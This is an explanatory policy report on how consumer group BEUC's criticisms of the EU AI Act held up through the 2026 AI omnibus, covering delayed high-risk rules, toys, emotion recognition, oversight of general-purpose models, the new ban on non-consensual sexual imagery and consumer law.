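Most of BEUC's criticisms from December 2023 still apply to the Act three years later. Companies can still use emotion recognition on consumers, ordinary virtual assistants have few duties beyond disclosure, and the Act doesn't require independent audits of general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU amended the law, postponing the high-risk requirements and narrowing some of them, and BEUC defended rules it had earlier called underwhelming.

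### BEUC's reaction to the vote of March 2024

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. BEUC's comment that day was warmer than its December release, in which Pachl had complained that ChatGPT and Bard would "not get the guardrails necessary for consumers to trust them". In EUbusiness' *EU Parliament adopts landmark AI law* (2024), Pachl says the EU is "rightfully making clear" that a technology as powerful as AI needs guardrails.

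These statements are compatible, since one can welcome the principle of a law and still think it does too little. The two provisions Pachl praised in March, the ban on social scoring and access to collective redress, were also in the December release. EUbusiness quoted only two sentences, so it may have left out criticism.

Food Ingredients First's *EU Parliament approves AI Act* (2024), a trade report from the following day, gives the opposite impression, quoting BEUC calling the result "underwhelming" and Pachl warning about companies' goodwill. But these quotations match the December release almost word for word, so the reporter probably took them from it, which makes them weak evidence of what BEUC thought in March.

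The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. A few days later Agustín Reyna, now BEUC's director general, told Euronews (2024) that many consumer products fell outside the Act's scope. He said the EU still had to consider how to regulate applications like ChatGPT, a point similar to BEUC's complaint in December 2023.

### The AI omnibus and its new dates

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act. Parliament and the Council reached agreement on it on 7 May 2026. According to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the two institutions fast-tracked it so that the new deadlines would take effect before the old ones arrived. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

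EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the EU diplomatic service's copy of the Council's statement on the final vote, gives the new dates for high-risk systems. They affect BEUC's points as follows:

| Rule | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties, including those for chatbots | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
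| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and life insurance pricing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Supporters argued that companies could not reasonably comply yet. The standards, which are technical specifications that show a company how to meet a general requirement such as accuracy, were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing products. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus as published, attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to these delays. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) said the new timetable would help ensure that standards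 were ready before the rules applied. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister who spoke for the Council, promised businesses greater legal certainty.

The late standards are a reasonable argument for a delay, because an insurer that must show its pricing system is accurate enough needs to know how to measure accuracy. But they don't explain the permanent changes, such as the exemption for machinery, and the delay leaves consumers without the delayed protections in the meantime.

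BEUC had opposed any delay. In *Next steps AI Omnibus* (2026), it asked that any postponement at least be "unconditional and non-renewable". The omnibus meets the first request by setting fixed dates, but a later law could move them again.

BEUC responded on the day of the deal in *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026). It regretted the delays and the exemption for machinery, but it welcomed the decision to keep toys and medical devices in the Act and said that negotiators had blocked the most harmful proposals. Amnesty International's *EU*, a joint statement with EDRi, Access Now and other groups, went further and urged Parliament and the Council to reject the whole law.

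Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. More than three times as many members abstained as in the 2024 vote on the Act itself.

When the Council adopted the omnibus on 29 June, BEUC published an explanation for consumers, *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026). It describes insurance more precisely than the 2023 release, referring to the pricing of life and health insurance instead of "insurance using AI". But it implies that all the delayed protections were originally due to apply from August 2026. The original date for toys and medical devices was August 2027, so the omnibus delayed those rules by one year rather than two.

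### Emotion recognition

The ban took effect in February 2025 with the scope negotiators had agreed in 2023. The Commission published guidelines on the banned practices, with legal explanations and examples, but they can't extend the ban to situations the law leaves out. The Commission's overview of the Act still lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses.

The omnibus added a ninth banned practice but did not extend the ban on emotion recognition to cover consumers. It also postponed the high-risk rules, which were meant to make other uses safer. The Commission lists biometrics among the areas where these rules now start on 2 December 2027.

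White & Case notes that the postponement does not cover the transparency duties, so a shop that uses AI to read its customers' faces has had to tell them since 2 August 2026. But the high-risk requirements, including the one on accuracy, will not apply until December 2027, almost four years after BEUC complained that such systems were inaccurate.

### Toys, machinery and virtual assistants

BEUC said in 2023 that the political agreement did not class AI toys as high-risk. By March 2026, it was trying to keep them in the high-risk category. Parliament had adopted a negotiating position that, according to BEUC's *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026), would remove many consumer products, including children's toys, from the Act's direct scope. The May deal dropped this proposal.

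Toys can therefore still be high-risk, but the omnibus makes it harder for some of them to qualify. One way to qualify is for the AI to be a "safety component" of a product that needs an outside check, and the omnibus narrows that term. According to its recital 7, the AI must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and the provider decides the intended purpose. Software that only assists the user or adds convenience does not count.

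The maker of a doll with a built-in chatbot could argue that the chatbot is there to entertain and so is not a safety component, even if it sometimes gives a child bad advice. White & Case reads the change a little more cautiously. In its view, such systems are excluded only if their failure would not create health or safety risks. The doll could also count as high-risk if the AI system is considered the toy itself. Even so, BEUC's 2023 description of toys is probably more accurate now than when BEUC wrote it.

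High-risk status would not guarantee an outside inspection either. According to Recital 20, if product law lets a maker check its own product against official standards, the maker can keep doing so after adding high-risk AI.

The Commission can also limit the Act's requirements for particular products later through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given to it by a law. BEUC fears this will lead to more deregulation. Under recital 5, the Commission can use this power only where another EU law gives equivalent protection, and the overall level of protection must not fall. How well these conditions protect consumers will depend on how strictly the Commission judges equivalence. The Council's statement calls these rules "implementing acts", but the published law makes them delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block.

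Machinery has already left the Act's direct scope. The Commission can instead add safety requirements for high-risk AI under the separate machinery regulation. BEUC objected that sector rules were not designed with AI in mind. That describes the existing rules well, but the Commission's new power is meant to correct the problem, so the size of the gap depends on which requirements it adds and when.

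Little has changed for virtual assistants. The duties to make disclosures and mark synthetic speech have applied since August 2026, although makers of assistants already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to start marking it. BEUC's complaint about relying on companies' goodwill still applies to the quality of an assistant's advice.

The ninth ban is a bigger change for everyday AI. From 2 December 2026, companies may not sell systems intended to create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image tools if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no adequate safeguards against it. Recital 12's examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse such requests and filtering its output. A provider therefore has a legal duty to prevent a specific harm even if its product is not high-risk, the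 kind of protection BEUC found missing in 2023.

BEUC called the ban welcome but "long overdue" and linked it to the scandal over Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI that people had used on X to generate thousands of sexualised images of women and children. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, presented the ban as a key part of Parliament's mandate. The ban seems to have resulted much more from the Grok scandal than from BEUC's earlier campaign, which had focused on other uses.

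### The filter on high-risk status

The omnibus kept the filter that BEUC had opposed in October 2023. The 2026 dispute was about whether companies that exempt their systems would still have to register them in the EU's public database.

BEUC asked Parliament and the Council to restore the registration requirement, which the Commission had proposed to drop, and to keep it detailed enough for the public to check whether an exemption was justified. The negotiators restored it but reduced the information companies must provide. According to Recital 22, this strikes a better balance without weakening protection. BEUC replied that the shorter entries would make public oversight harder.

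BEUC has the better argument here, because outsiders need enough detail to spot a bad exemption. Authorities can still request the company's full assessment, but they first need a reason to single out that system, and a vague entry is less likely to give them one.

### General-purpose models

The 2025 code of practice is voluntary, so it can't fill the gap BEUC saw on independent audits. Public supervision has become stronger, however. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, and the omnibus has expanded its AI Office's responsibilities. The office now supervises most AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, such as ChatGPT. National authorities remain responsible in some areas, including law enforcement and financial institutions.

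The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. It can demand information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. An inspection by a public authority can be at least as demanding as an audit that a company pays for. But the AI Office decides whether to investigate, while BEUC wanted mandatory checks for every such model.

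Some AI systems will face independent audits under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The omnibus also puts the AI Office in charge of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The office is supposed to start its assessments of these systems from the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. But an audit of a platform may reveal little about the model inside it, and the audit requirement would not cover the same model in a small company's app.

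Under the new arrangement, a national authority that receives a consumer complaint about ChatGPT, for example, can ask the AI Office to act. The office must tell the authority within four months that it intends to act or explain why not. The consumer has no equivalent right to an explanation.

All this depends on having enough staff. Recital 29 says the Commission should give the AI Office adequate resources, including permanent technical experts, but the recital does not itself provide the funding. The omnibus acknowledges that national enforcement, which Pachl had called crucial in 2023, was slow to start. CAIDP Europe's *Call for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* describes a letter, led by BEUC, asking for national authorities to be independent.

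### Have other laws become a safety net?

Pachl had named product safety law, consumer law and the GDPR as the laws that should protect consumers where the AI Act did not. A proposed AI liability law, meant to protect people from faults caused by AI, could have added to that protection. BEUC was following the proposal closely when Euronews asked Reyna about it in August 2024, but the Commission later withdrew it.

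Data protection law may become weaker. The Commission has proposed letting companies rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data, which BEUC says would remove the need to ask for consent. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating this proposal when the AI omnibus entered into force.

The AI omnibus lets more companies process sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias in AI systems. BEUC called this "uncontrolled processing", which is an exaggeration, because Recital 9 allows it only exceptionally, where strictly necessary, and with the safeguards that already applied to high-risk systems. BEUC can reasonably argue that those safeguards are too weak. But consumers also have an interest in allowing this processing, since a lender may need data on ethnicity to discover that its system discriminates.

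BEUC has most reason for hope in consumer law. On 10 November 2026, the day before the Commission was due to propose the Digital Fairness Act, BEUC announced its support in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. The proposal targets practices such as addictive design, unfair personalisation and dark patterns (interfaces built to push people into choices they would not otherwise make). An AI assistant that steers its owner towards expensive purchases might come under these rules even if it is not high-risk under the AI Act. The accompanying package would give the Commission powers to enforce consumer law.

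In that release, BEUC again called consumer law a "safety net", but added that "this safety net needed to be reworked". Reyna had likewise said in 2024 that consumer law would apply to AI products but had not been designed for them. The existing directive on unfair commercial practices dates from 2005. The Digital Fairness Act still has to pass Parliament and the Council, and the AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law.

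Collective redress, the gain Pachl stressed in both December 2023 and March 2024, is also less useful for now. Under the Act, consumer groups can sue only over provisions that already apply, such as a ban or a transparency duty. They can't yet claim that a health insurer's inaccurate pricing system breaches the high-risk requirements, because those start in December 2027. The right to know that a high-risk system is in use is delayed until then too.
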